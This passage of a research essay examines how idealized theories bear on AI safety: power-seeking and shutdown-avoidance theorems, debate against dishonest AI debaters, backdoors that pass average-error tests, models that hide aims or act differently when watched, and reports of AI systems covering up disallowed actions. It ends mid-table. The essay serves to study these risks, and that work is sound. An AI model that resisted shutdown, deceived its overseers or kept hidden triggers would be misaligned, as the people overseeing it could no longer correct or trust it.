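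"Logical Induction" describes a reasoner that gives every mathematical statement a probability and revises it each day. The paper treats each probability as the price of a share that pays a dollar if the statement is true. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. A trader is any strategy that a computer can work out in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the number of days so far.

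Many good properties follow from this condition. For example, if the price of a statement kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at 40 cents and sell it at 60, making unlimited profit. A logical inductor can't be exploited this way, so its prices must converge. Similar arguments show that the limiting probabilities are consistent with one another. If the digits of π are hard to predict, the reasoner also learns to assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that a particular late digit is 7.

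But the condition only forbids infinite profits. If the price swings a trillion times before settling, the trader makes 200 billion dollars, and the reasoner is still a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on any finite number of days does not affect whether the condition holds. One could therefore replace the first billion years of probabilities with random numbers, and all the guarantees about the limit would still hold.

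For wide networks, a theorem may give a rate of convergence but leave the constant unknown. The problem is worse for logical induction, because no program can compute, for every provable statement and each threshold such as 99% or 99.9%, a day after which the statement's probability will stay above that threshold. Such a program would let us decide whether any given statement is provable. We would search for a proof while checking whether the statement's probability was ever below a threshold after the computed day. For an unprovable statement, this must eventually happen, since its probability converges to a value below 1. But Turing and Church showed in the 1930s that no program can decide provability in general. Such days might still be computable for restricted kinds of statement, and those might be the ones that matter in practice.

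Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Unlike AIXI, it can in principle run on a computer, whereas an earlier proposal by Hutter and co-authors had no computable approximation. It also showed that one method can meet many demands that people had previously proposed separately. The result can help answer what good reasoning about logic could mean without a limit on how long the algorithm takes to reach good beliefs, but a developer who wanted to rely on a particular system's beliefs at a given time would need such a limit.

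### One end state or a choice of three

A well-known theorem about power uses a different idealization, in which agents always act optimally. Several writers have argued that intelligent agents will tend to seek resources and avoid being shut down, because this helps with almost any goal. Others reply that this attributes human drives to machines. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) made the dispute more precise by studying these idealized agents.

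Suppose an agent has two actions. The first leads to a single end state, such as being switched off, where it stays forever. The second leads to a choice of three end states. Each end state has a reward, and we draw the four rewards independently from the same continuous distribution. Each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the second action is optimal with probability 3/4. If it led to 99 end states instead of three, the probability would be 99%.

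The theorem doesn't need random rewards. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the end states in 24 ways, and in 18 of these the highest reward is in the group of three. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this count: if one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, the larger set is optimal under at least as many rearrangements of any reward function. They apply it to a version of Pac-Man with the usual scoring removed. If a ghost is to the left, moving left ends the game, while other directions keep thousands of outcomes available, so most reward functions favour staying alive.

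"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the power of a state as the average, over reward functions, of the best reward the agent could get from there on. If rewards are distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, a single end state has a power of 1/2, and a state with a choice of three end states has a power of 3/4. An action that leads to more power isn't always more likely to be optimal. In the paper's example, one action leads to a power of 3/4 and the other to 2/3, yet the second is optimal twice as often.

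The theorem about larger sets also assumes unlimited patience, since the agent cares only about its average reward over an infinite future. If each action first leads to an intermediate state with its own random reward, an agent with no patience considers only that reward and chooses the larger set half the time. If the agent instead values reward at each step half as much as at the step before, and the rewards are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probability is 67.5%. The probability reaches 75% only in the limit of unlimited patience, but the agent already tends to choose the larger set well before that.

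### Agents that make mistakes

Now suppose that the agent chooses optimally with probability $q$ and otherwise picks one of the two actions at random. It takes the action that leads to three end states with probability

$$\frac{3}{4}q + \frac{1}{2}(1-q) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{q}{4}.$$

This de-idealizes the agent by varying a single parameter, $q$. The tendency weakens steadily and disappears only at $q = 0$, so it passes Earman's test for a genuine effect. But the result depends on what the agent does when it isn't optimal.

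| Agent | Probability of choosing the larger set |
|---|---|
| Always optimal | 75% |
| Optimal half the time, otherwise random | 62.5% |
| Always picks the lowest reward | 75% |
| Optimal half the time, otherwise accepts shutdown | 37.5% |

The third agent is as incompetent as possible, yet it shows the full effect because the lowest reward is also likely to be in the larger set. The fourth is more competent but usually accepts shutdown. The tendency therefore doesn't require optimality, and optimality is the wrong measure of its strength.

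Turner and Prasad Tadepalli built on this in 2022 by showing that a decision-making procedure tends to choose the larger set if it is retargetable. Roughly, this means that rearranging the rewards redirects its choices, and that more rearrangements lead it to the larger set than to the smaller. The first three agents in the table are retargetable (the second for any $q$ above zero), but the fourth is not. Many kinds of imperfect agent meet the condition, including some that learn from experience. This improves on the first theorem, which required a perfect agent.

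Retargetability can still fail for an agent with limited knowledge. Turner and colleagues had already described such a case. Going left leads to two end states that are easy to reach. Going right leads to three, but two of them require one particular action out of an astronomically large number. An optimal agent goes right with probability 3/5. An agent that has learned by trial and error knows of only one end state on the right, so it goes right with probability 1/3. The limited agent still prefers the side with more options, counting only those it knows how to reach. Applying the theorem to a real system would therefore require knowing which options that system knows how to reach.

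The other weak point is the word "most". Counting rearrangements of rewards gives each one equal weight, but developers try to choose good rewards. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that it may be hard to specify rewards that don't encourage bad forms of power-seeking. That is plausible, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assumed that a trained agent has learned some goal consistent with its training rewards, but that training leaves open how it values situations it hasn't met. They proved that such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown if it must choose between shutting down and continuing in a new situation. Their result doesn't assume that the agent pursues the reward its designers wrote down, but it still assumes that training produces an agent with a goal, and that the possible goals are spread fairly evenly over the unfamiliar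 outcomes. An agent that had learned a general habit of accepting shutdown would violate this last assumption.

Turner later became a critic of the original paper. In 2022 Turner argued that reward shapes an agent's behaviour during training but isn't necessarily something the trained agent wants. In 2023 Turner wrote of sometimes fantasizing about retracting the paper, because it might lead people to think that optimal policies help predict what training produces. The paper said that it didn't prove that superintelligent agents would seek power, but also that its authors expected the main conclusions to generalize, and readers could easily remember the title and forget the conditions. The theorems are a good reply to the objection that worries about power only project human drives onto machines, but they are much weaker evidence about any particular trained system.

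### Optimal play in debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI safety via debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a human judge decides which one won. Irving and his coauthors hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie.

Suppose the question is whether a million numbers add up to a certain total, and the judge has time to check only one of them. A dishonest debater claims a false total. The honest debater asks the dishonest one for the totals of the two halves. At least one of these must also be false, and the honest debater picks a false one. After 20 such steps, a single number remains, and the judge can see that the claim about it is wrong without adding up all million numbers.

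Irving and co-authors showed that if two debaters play optimally, a judge limited to polynomial time can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Without a debate, the same judge can check answers to problems in the class NP if somebody supplies a short proof. PSPACE also includes questions about who wins a game with many alternating moves, for which nobody knows how to write a short proof. The judge sees only one line of play, but can trust it because neither debater could have done better.

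A perfect debater may need to know the outcome of every possible debate. If a debate has 100 moves with two choices at each, there are about 10³⁰ possible debates. The theorem therefore assumes an ability that no real system has, which leaves open whether honesty still wins without it.

In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described how the honest debater can lose. If it knows the total is false but can't work out which half contains the error, it has to guess at each of the 20 steps, so its chance of finding the false number is about one in a million. The dishonest debater can win even if it doesn't know where the error is either.

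This can happen with real mathematical claims. Suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two large primes, and a dishonest debater says it is prime because it has no factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't produce a factor, and finding one may be impossible in practice. The honest debater could win here by presenting the test, but other questions may have no such alternative. Barnes and Christiano called this the problem of obfuscated arguments. It can't be seen from the idealized theorem, which assumes optimal play, because a perfect debater would always find the factor.

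### Protocols for limited debaters

Later theorists put the limit on computing power into the theorem itself. In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest one that uses exponentially many. This is possible because, for example, an honest debater that has added up a million numbers knows the total of every part, so no opponent can hide an error from it. The guarantee is narrower, however. It covers questions that the honest debater can answer by carrying out the whole calculation, but not arguments with too many steps for it to work through.

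The same three theorists addressed that case in 2025. In their protocol, one debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each a probability, and the prover can challenge these estimates as too high or too low. Suppose one step in an argument of 1,000 steps is false, but nobody knows which. The estimator can give each step a probability of 99.9%, and the prover can't show that any particular estimate is wrong. If the conclusion needs all 1,000 steps and the estimates are independent, its probability is only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, so the obfuscated argument no longer succeeds.

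An estimator could treat a correct argument of 1,000 steps in the same way, and the prover would struggle to show that an estimate of 99.9% should have been 100%. The theorem therefore requires that small changes in the estimates have little effect on the conclusion. An argument that rests on many independent pieces of evidence might meet this condition, but a long mathematical proof generally wouldn't, at least in its usual form. When the condition holds, an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent.

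So honesty still wins when the debaters are limited, but only for some questions. These results are also a good argument for starting from optimal play, because the 2018 theorem gave people a precise claim to attack. Barnes and Christiano found how it fails for weaker debaters, and later protocols repaired part of that failure. This work took seven years, and each step addressed the same question of whether an honest debater can beat a dishonest one.

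The theorems also idealize training and the judge. They show that a winning honest strategy exists, but not that training will find it, and they assume that the judge is reliable about the final, simple claim. A judge who is right about 99% of such claims is not reliable enough if the dishonest debater can choose where to put its error, because the debater will choose a claim from the other 1%. Better debaters make this worse because they are better at finding the claims the judge gets wrong.

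Experiments can test these assumptions together. In 2024 Akbir Khan and co-authors had language models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without one. This is encouraging, but the debaters' advantage was having read the story, and they could quote it to support their claims. The complexity theorems are about a harder case, in which the judge has all the relevant information but can't follow the reasoning.

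## Using wide-network theorems as evidence about AI safety

AI safety researchers use theorems about infinitely wide networks, usually to argue about what a trained network contains or which behaviour training favours. For such an argument to hold, they must also show that the real network resembles the infinite-width limit in the respect that matters for safety. Theorists have mostly checked the resemblance in other respects, such as average accuracy.

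### Random features and learned goals

*NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features* (2021), a LessWrong post, takes its main points from Yang and Hu and applies them to two infinite-width models, the NTK and a Gaussian process model of Bayesian learning. In the second model, we imagine drawing a vast number of random networks and keeping those that fit the training data. With the $1/\sqrt{n}$ factor and infinite width $n$, the hidden features of the networks we keep have the same distribution as those of the networks we discard. In both models, a useful feature such as a car detector would have to exist before training.

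The post's argument bears on goals, although the post does not mention them. Suppose we want to know if a network has learned to represent whether it is being watched. Both limits imply that it has not, whatever the network, so they can't settle what internal structure real networks acquire. The failure of the limits doesn't show that networks have goals either, since a network can learn to detect cars without having goals.

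In the comments, John Wentworth objected that features might be combinations of neurons, which could change even if no single neuron does. The post's author agreed that some combinations change, such as the one that weights each neuron by its effect on the output, but expected almost all others not to. Wentworth thought that principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most, would find the ones that change. That seems unlikely in a wide network. At a width of 10,000, training moves the hidden representation by a distance of about 1, while a component with a tenth of the total variation has a typical size of about 32. Training therefore changes such a component by at most about 3%, or 0.3% at a width of a million.

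Wentworth also pointed out that the NTK allows some transfer between tasks, because training on one task changes where the network starts on the next. The author conceded this but called it the weakest kind of transfer. It helps only if the answers to the two tasks are correlated, not merely because both tasks involve eyes. If the second task is the first with its signs flipped, the network starts with twice the error it would have had starting from zero, even though the same features would be useful for both.

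Another commenter pointed out that large random networks contain subnetworks that work well without training, so car detectors might be present from the start. The author replied that such detectors would be far too rare to affect what the kernel learns. Finding a good subnetwork also requires searching through exponentially many candidates, which is itself a form of training.

Wentworth wanted experiments more than proofs, and the author found a study that compared ordinary networks with the kernels computed from their own gradients. The kernels were 0.5 points less accurate on handwritten digits, 13 on CIFAR and 18 on a subset of ImageNet. Wentworth called this a moderate update towards the post's claim. The widening gap is suggestive, but accuracy is indirect evidence about features.

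A more direct test would use a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a concept such as "this request is harmful" from the hidden layer's activations. An experimenter would train one probe on the network before training, one on the network after training, and one on the linearized network trained on the same data. A probe can do fairly well even on random features, so the comparison matters more than any single score. The experimenter would then alter the activations along each probe's direction and see whether the network's behaviour changes. If this changes the behaviour of only the normally trained network, and still does so as the width grows, the kernel theorems are no guide to how that network represents harmful requests.

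Fine-tuning is a more promising case for the kernel argument. If a developer trains a language model to refuse harmful requests and the model stays in the kernel regime around its pretrained weights, the refusals come from reweighting features it already had, and the features that supported harmful answers are still there. One could test whether the model stays in this regime by fine-tuning the model and its linearized version on the same examples, then comparing their answers to requests unlike any in the training set. Close agreement on those requests, not just on familiar ones, would support the inference.

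### A theorem about what infinite width can learn

The mean-field limit does allow feature learning. Vaintrob and Hänni (2026) proved in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* that, for one kind of learning, the limit's infinite supply of neurons doesn't make it possible to learn things that no real network can.

Their inputs are lists of $d$ signs, each +1 or −1, and the target is a function of those signs. Under their assumptions, an infinitely wide network can learn a target from polynomially many data points (at most a fixed power of $d$) exactly when some network with polynomial width and weights of polynomial size can compute it with small error. Networks of polynomial width can also learn these targets from polynomially many data points.

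The learner is Bayesian. It starts from randomly drawn weights and gives each network a weight proportional to

$$e^{-n\beta \times \text{training error}},$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the data count. The factor of $n$ is needed because the prior (the distribution of the random weights) also has a stronger effect in wider networks.

The proof measures a target's difficulty by the probability that a random network computes it with error at most $\varepsilon$. In the mean-field scaling, this probability falls roughly as $e^{-ns}$, where $n$ is the number of neurons and $s$ is the target's reduced entropy. If $s = 0.5$, each additional neuron multiplies the probability by about 0.61.

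If a small network can compute the target, $s$ stays small, because a wide network can contain many near-copies of each of the small network's neurons. With two layers and 20 inputs, a copy has to match about 21 weights, ignoring biases. If each weight has a 5% chance of being close enough, a neuron is a good copy with probability $0.05^{21}$, so $s$ is at most about 63 at any width.

In the other direction, one can approximate the infinitely wide network by averaging a limited number of its neurons. If each neuron's term in the average is between -1 and 1 in a two-layer network, a standard bound on random sampling shows that some choice of about 2,900 neurons comes within 0.1 of the infinite network's output on all of the million possible lists of 20 signs. Deeper networks are harder to approximate because the chosen neurons take their inputs from other chosen neurons. Vaintrob and Hänni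 keep the few directions in which the data strongly affect the hidden layer and replace the rest with fresh random noise, which barely changes the output.

Kernel methods provably lack this property, because they need more than polynomially many examples to learn parities (products of some of the input's signs), which small networks can compute. So the theorem gives researchers a good reason to prefer the mean-field limit when they ask what a network could learn. If a small network can compute whether it is being tested, the infinite-width model can learn to do so too, so someone who studies only that model won't miss the possibility because of the model's width.

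### From the theorem to a trained model

Vaintrob and Hänni say they don't claim that ordinary training finds the Bayesian solution or that their constants are practical. Their assumptions differ in several ways from how language models are trained.

| In the theorem | In a typical language model |
|---|---|
| Bayesian learning | gradient descent, usually with an adaptive optimizer |
| Uniformly random signs as inputs | text, in which most sequences never occur |
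| Bounded activation function | often unbounded |
| Fixed depth, with exponents that grow with depth | dozens of layers |
| Mean-field scaling | scaling varies between developers |

The assumption of a bounded activation is probably harmless, since one can cut off a ReLU at some large value. The exponents in the width bounds are a bigger problem. A 28 by 28 pixel image has 784 inputs, and if the required width were only the fifth power of that, it would be about $3 \times 10^{14}$. Vaintrob says the bounds for deep networks are only of theoretical interest, and hopes to remove the dependence on depth with an extra assumption about how smoothly the networks respond to their inputs.

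Gradient descent can also fail on targets that are learnable according to the theorem. Suppose the target is the product of an unknown subset of 100 input signs. There are $2^{100}$ possible subsets, and their products are uncorrelated. For the squared loss, the target affects the gradient only through its correlation with the derivative of the network's output. Averaged over all subsets, the square of that correlation is at most about $10^{-30}$ of the derivative's average square. Random variation between training examples would hide such a small signal unless there were roughly $10^{30}$ examples. A Bayesian learner needs far fewer examples because it compares whole functions with the data, with no limit on computation time.

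On tasks that gradient descent does learn, it may be closer to Bayesian learning. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, found that the functions that stochastic gradient descent (SGD, which uses a random batch of examples at each step) reaches most often tend to have high Bayesian probability. The forum post expressed doubt that this would hold for complex tasks. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026), in *Almost Bayesian*, argue that late in training, SGD behaves like a modified Bayesian learner if it settles into a steady state. But their result is local, so it doesn't determine which region of weights training reaches, and two regions might contain networks that behave very differently.

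The theorem's use of average error also limits what it shows about safety. Suppose a model should always answer +1, but answers −1 whenever the first 20 signs are all positive. This happens on about one input in a million, so the mean squared error is only about four millionths, and a learner with this backdoor can still meet the theorem's standard. The small network in the proof matches the infinite one on every input, but it comes from selecting neurons. A small network trained separately may behave differently on the rare inputs.

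For interpretability, Vaintrob hopes that the simpler mechanisms found at infinite width are enough to capture the regularities that finite networks learn. In the mean-field picture, each neuron has one of a limited number of jobs, and many neurons share each job, so researchers could study the jobs without tracking every neuron. Vaintrob suggests that a large model might contain many simple circuits, each using so little of the network that the network is effectively infinitely wide for that circuit, though the circuits compete for shared resources such as the total size of the weights. Modular addition (adding numbers as on a clock face) provides some evidence for this view, since narrow networks trained by gradient descent and infinitely wide mean-field models learn the same mechanism, which represents numbers as waves.

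The picture fails when a single neuron performs a function. Vaintrob acknowledges that this happens in some circuits, notably in vision models, and would probably need a separate analysis. He also cautions that real models are not close to the infinite-width limit, and that the theory is cleanest for Bayesian learning.

An experimenter can look for specialized neurons by deleting a random half of a hidden layer and doubling the output weights of the rest. In a two-layer mean-field network of width 10,000, this should change the output by about 1%. The experimenter should separately check safety-relevant behaviour, such as refusals or the response to a suspected trigger. If that behaviour disappears when one particular neuron is missing, the averaging argument doesn't apply to it, even if it works for the rest of the network. If the behaviour survives, the experimenter should next test whether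 separately trained networks of several widths respond the same way to interference with the proposed mechanism.

### Is singular learning theory about infinite data?

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a theory of Bayesian learning for models in which many settings of the weights give the same function. In AXRP's podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Murfet explains that any setting of a network's weights can be moved in some directions without changing what the network computes. Regions with more of this freedom take up more of the weight space.

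Let $N$ be the number of data points, and let $F$ be minus the logarithm of the total Bayesian weight of a region, so that a lower $F$ means a more probable region. Then

$$F = N L + \lambda \log N - (m-1)\log\log N + \text{terms that stay bounded},$$

where $L$ is the training loss of the region's best solution. The learning coefficient $\lambda$ measures the effective number of parameters. It is half the ordinary number when no weights are redundant, and smaller otherwise. The multiplicity $m$ is a whole number that makes a smaller correction. If two regions fit the data equally well, the one with the smaller $\lambda$ eventually wins, a theorem that *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* describes as holding in the limit of infinite data.

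A network with two weights shows how accurate the expansion can be. Let $f(x) = abx$, with $a$ and $b$ distributed uniformly between −1 and 1, inputs of ±1 and a correct output of 0. The loss is $a^2b^2$, so when $a$ is zero, the loss is zero for any $b$. Here $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$. The last column uses the classical formula, which counts each weight as a full parameter.

| Data points | Exact F | Leading terms of SLT | Classical formula |
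|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.23 | 0.78 | 4.61 |
| 1,000 | 2.08 | 1.52 | 6.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.96 | 4.28 | 13.82 |

SLT is much closer even with 100 data points, but its error slowly approaches 0.81 rather than zero because the bounded terms remain.

In April 2026, commenters on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* argued about these terms. One asked whether SLT already explained why SGD on large networks generalizes. Lucius answered that SLT covers a special case of Bayesian learning and doesn't show why the solutions it favours are good. Another critic, evidently Hänni (the comment mentions a proof in preparation with Vaintrob), objected that SLT takes the amount of data to infinity, which is "the opposite of overparametrized". To this critic, that seemed a strange limit for studying generalization, which is about guessing correctly from little data.

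Murfet replied that SLT is no more a theory of infinite data than any other statistical theory that uses averages. Much of its mathematics concerns the difference between the loss on a finite data set and the average loss, and its effects appear at ordinary data sizes. He accepted that the bounded terms could outweigh the leading ones at any given $N$, but said that the same is true of many successful approximations and that the question can be settled only by experiment. Hänni thought that theorists could also work out some cases on paper, and guessed that networks usually start to generalize before the leading terms outweigh the bounded ones. The guess was weak for most reasonable cases of Bayesian learning, fairly strong for mildly overparametrized networks, and strong for the infinite-width limit.

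The two-weight example supports Murfet, but a safety argument would compare two solutions in a large network. Suppose both solutions fit the training data perfectly, but the first follows instructions and the second follows them only when it might be observed. If $\lambda$ is larger by 10 for the second, the leading terms favour the first by $10 \log N$, or about 138 for a million data points. But if the bounded terms favour the second by 0.2 per neuron, they outweigh that advantage in a network with more than about 690 neurons.

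| Width | Advantage of the second solution in the bounded terms | Data needed before the first solution wins |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 490 million |
| 2,000 | 400 | 2 × 10¹⁷ |

If the difference in $\lambda$ also grew in proportion to the width, the amount of data needed would stay the same. So the dispute depends on how both differences scale, which we can't learn from these invented numbers. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* accepts that SLT is right for any fixed network with enough data, but warns that its errors with finite data may be exponentially large in something like the number of parameters.

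Hänni seems to have the better argument for very wide networks. Murfet has noted elsewhere that a prior which is positive everywhere does not affect the leading terms. At any fixed width, $\lambda$ and $m$ are therefore the same for the prior that leads to a kernel method and the mean-field prior, although the two priors lead to very different generalization as the width grows. The difference has to come from the terms that SLT treats as small. Hänni also gave the case of a learner that accepts any network whose outputs are within a fixed distance of the training answers. Every solution away from the boundary is still accepted after a small change in any direction, so $\lambda$ is zero for all of them and cannot rank them.

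An experimenter could test the safety argument by building a small task with two such solutions and sampling networks from the Bayesian distribution at several data sizes. If $m$ is the same for both solutions, the logarithm of the odds between them should be nearly linear in $\log N$, with the difference in $\lambda$ as the slope and the bounded terms as the intercept. Repeating this at several widths would show whether the intercept grows faster than the slope. Hänni also doubts that current methods estimate $\lambda$ accurately, so the experimenter should first try them on models where the answer is known, such as the one with two weights. The experimenter could then train the networks from the small task by SGD and count how often each solution appears, to test whether the Bayesian odds predict what a developer would get.

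## Deciding which idealized theory is worth pursuing for AI safety

A researcher has to choose a project before anyone knows whether the idealized limit it studies resembles real networks. Most published advice on choosing comes from people defending their own choice, and they disagree about whether idealized theory can help much with safety.

### Working on an unproved hypothesis

Most work on wide networks relies on the Discretization Hypothesis, the belief that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones. Simon and colleagues also apply it to depth and training step size. A network with many layers might approximate a process that transforms its input continuously, and training in small steps might approximate a smooth flow. On this view, bigger models perform better because they have less discretization error, and people accept some error because smaller models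 are cheaper.

If finite size had a general benefit that nobody could get any other way, the hypothesis would be false. The effect of step size in training shows how hard it is to establish such a benefit. Suppose the loss along one direction is $\tfrac{1}{2}sw^2$, where $s$ is the curvature. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $w$ by $1 - \eta s$, so training becomes unstable once $s$ exceeds $2/\eta$. With $\eta = 0.01$ the threshold is 200, and at $s = 210$ each step flips the sign of $w$ and increases its magnitude by 10%. Gradient flow, the limit of tiny steps, has no such threshold. When researchers train real networks on all the data at every step, the largest curvature typically rises to about $2/\eta$ and stays there. Finite steps therefore keep the network out of sharply curved regions, which sometimes improves its performance on new data.

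This apparent benefit of finite size doesn't refute the hypothesis, because a continuous process can provide it too. Simon and colleagues cite 2025 work by Jeremy Cohen and co-authors, who closely reproduced this kind of training with gradient flow plus a penalty on curvature. But the real networks then approximate a different limit, and a defender of the hypothesis could probably switch limits in a similar way to account for other finite-size effects.

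Simon and colleagues think that little mathematical work on large models makes sense without the hypothesis. It seems reasonable to build on it before it is settled, as long as people test each result separately. For example, μP helped developers reuse learning rates whether or not every network approximates an infinite one. But the hypothesis is about performance, and networks with almost the same loss can behave differently on rare, dangerous inputs. A safety researcher therefore needs further evidence even if the hypothesis is true.

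### Experiments before difficult proofs

Simon and colleagues advise newcomers to run experiments often and to include simple ones in every paper if possible. Experiments on networks are quick, take few resources, and show where a theory stops working. Simon and colleagues also think that a useful idea about a type of problem is generally worth more than a difficult theorem, even if conference reviewers disagree. They advise trying a few problems before going deep into one, as most of them did.

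In a 2026 interview published by Imbue, an AI company that funds some of this research, Simon compares small experiments to model bridges. Engineers can't build the Golden Gate Bridge ten times to see which design stands up, but a small model is informative only if they know how stresses change with size. If every length is divided by 100, the bridge's weight is divided by a million and the area of its supports by ten thousand, so the stress from its own weight is divided by 100. Similarly, a test on a narrow network can mislead unless the researcher knows what to keep fixed as the width grows.

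In *ARC progress update*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, credits most of its 2025 progress to a new, concrete goal, which was to estimate a network's behaviour more accurately than by running it on random inputs. This is ARC's own judgement, but outsiders can check progress towards the goal because anyone can run a network on random inputs.

### What a theory of training might miss

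In a review of the survey by Simon and colleagues, Chan objected that such a theory offers no hope of understanding what a particular network has learned. Suppose a theory correctly predicts that one training run in a hundred produces a model that hides its aims. This would be a good reason to change the training method, but a developer with one finished model would still not know whether that model hides its aims.

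Simon and colleagues partly accept this. They say their theory will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself, but they expect it to help safety by giving regulators a clearer description of AI systems and by supporting interpretability research, which studies a network's internals to work out how it produces its outputs. For instance, interpretability researchers often assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space and matters on only a few inputs, and a theory could show when these assumptions hold.

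Others think the missing part is a theory of data. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that alignment requires understanding how data shape a model's internal structure and how it generalizes. Large networks start out unorganized and acquire their structure during training, so a theory that assumes random inputs may leave out the source of what they learn. Simon and colleagues reply that we need both a theory of data and a theory of how networks learn from it.

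Which idealized theory is worth pursuing probably depends on the safety question. A limit is more likely to help researchers predict whether a fault in a small model will persist in a larger one than whether a model will pick up deceptive behaviour from its training text, which is largely a question about data.

### Developers that moved towards partial tools

Interpretability teams at two leading developers have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering to focus on solving safety problems directly. The team chooses problems where it has a comparative advantage and measures progress with experiments. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recommends tasks that stand in for important safety problems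 and that researchers can test on today's models.

A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had mainly tried to break networks down into understandable parts and explain how those parts interact. It now favours work that is likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside some basic science. One reason is that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better at this than earlier Claude models, which makes it riskier to rely on reading a model's written reasoning. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and developers need to find out why.

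Lindsey adds that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while tools that translate internal activity into text already underlie some of Anthropic's monitors. These tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. Still, the team's shift to partial methods is good evidence that they become useful sooner, because the team had spent years on the more ambitious approach. It is weaker evidence about infinite-width theory, which the team was not working on. An outside theorist also has no incidents to investigate, so may have a different comparative advantage.

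Empirical tools can rest on doubtful idealizations too. Many interpretability researchers believe in superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that this was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, an image model that had helped convince the field. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Cammarata calls the broader argument a working hypothesis and concludes that the outlook for understanding whole networks is better than people feared. If the paper is right about InceptionV1, toy models of superposition led to useful tools even though they misdescribed one of the best-known examples.

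### ARC's bet on theory

By contrast, ARC's returning executive director calls ARC's research agenda "an ambitious bet" in *returning to arc* (2026) and makes it the main focus of the next six months. ARC's theory also differs from a theory of average training because it takes a particular network's weights as input. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, the resulting explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, provided that an algorithm can use it to estimate what the network will do.

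If a model fails catastrophically on one input in 100 million, a million random tests have only about a 1% chance of finding a failure. Such rare failures motivate the method in ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), which passes an approximate probability distribution through the layers of a fully connected network without running the network on any input. At a fixed depth, estimating the average output of a random network of width $n$ to within about $\varepsilon$ by sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. This method takes time proportional to only $n/\varepsilon^2$, if $\varepsilon$ shrinks fast enough as the width grows.

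The theorem guarantees an advantage only at large enough widths, so the researchers tested networks of width 256 with four hidden layers. In some cases, their method matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. With roughly the arithmetic needed for $N$ samples, it sometimes estimated probabilities as low as $1/(100N)$ to within 30%. The method often took longer to run than sampling, since they had not seriously tried to make the code fast.

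The bigger limitation is that these networks were untrained. The method starts from Gaussian approximations and tracks the simplest departures from them, but training can make other departures important. ARC hopes to detect those departures by watching the network as it trains. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by an ARC researcher, says that the team doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure on toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

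*AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes some suitable toy examples from ARC, which are networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on algorithmic tasks. The largest that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, and a serious attempt to understand one with 432 parameters failed. Cammarata, by contrast, says we can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. These claims are compatible because identifying what a neuron responds to is much easier than explaining a network well enough to predict its behaviour.

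### Decisions before the first proof

None of these writers gives a complete procedure for choosing a project, but their advice and experience suggest starting with the safety question and what somebody would do differently once they had the answer. ARC, for example, starts from the probability of catastrophic failure, so a theorem that only controls average error would not be enough.

The next step, before proving the theorem, is to write down what the theory predicts for a network that people can train and how large the error should be. This makes it harder to choose a favourable test afterwards. The researcher should also decide which result would end the project. ARC's "red flag" is a candid start, but a stopping rule also needs a date and a number of failures.

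How much effort to put into a theory before first testing it depends on how soon a test is possible. The advice to try several problems favours a small initial effort on each. An ambitious theory may take years to apply to trained models, but researchers can often test part of it sooner, as ARC did with random networks.

### A hypothetical project

Suppose a developer wants to know whether safety training will remove a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, from a network of width 16,384. Repeated tests at that width are too expensive, so the developer would like to rely on tests on narrower networks.

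A theorist conjectures that under μP, with the data and number of training steps fixed, the trained network responds to the trigger at a rate of $r + c/n$, where $n$ is the width. The measured rates are 12% at width 256 and 8% at width 512, so $r = 4\%$ and $c/512 = 4\%$. Someone without a theory might instead assume that the rate keeps falling by a third with each doubling.

| Width | Theorist's formula | Falls by a third per doubling |
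|---|---|---|
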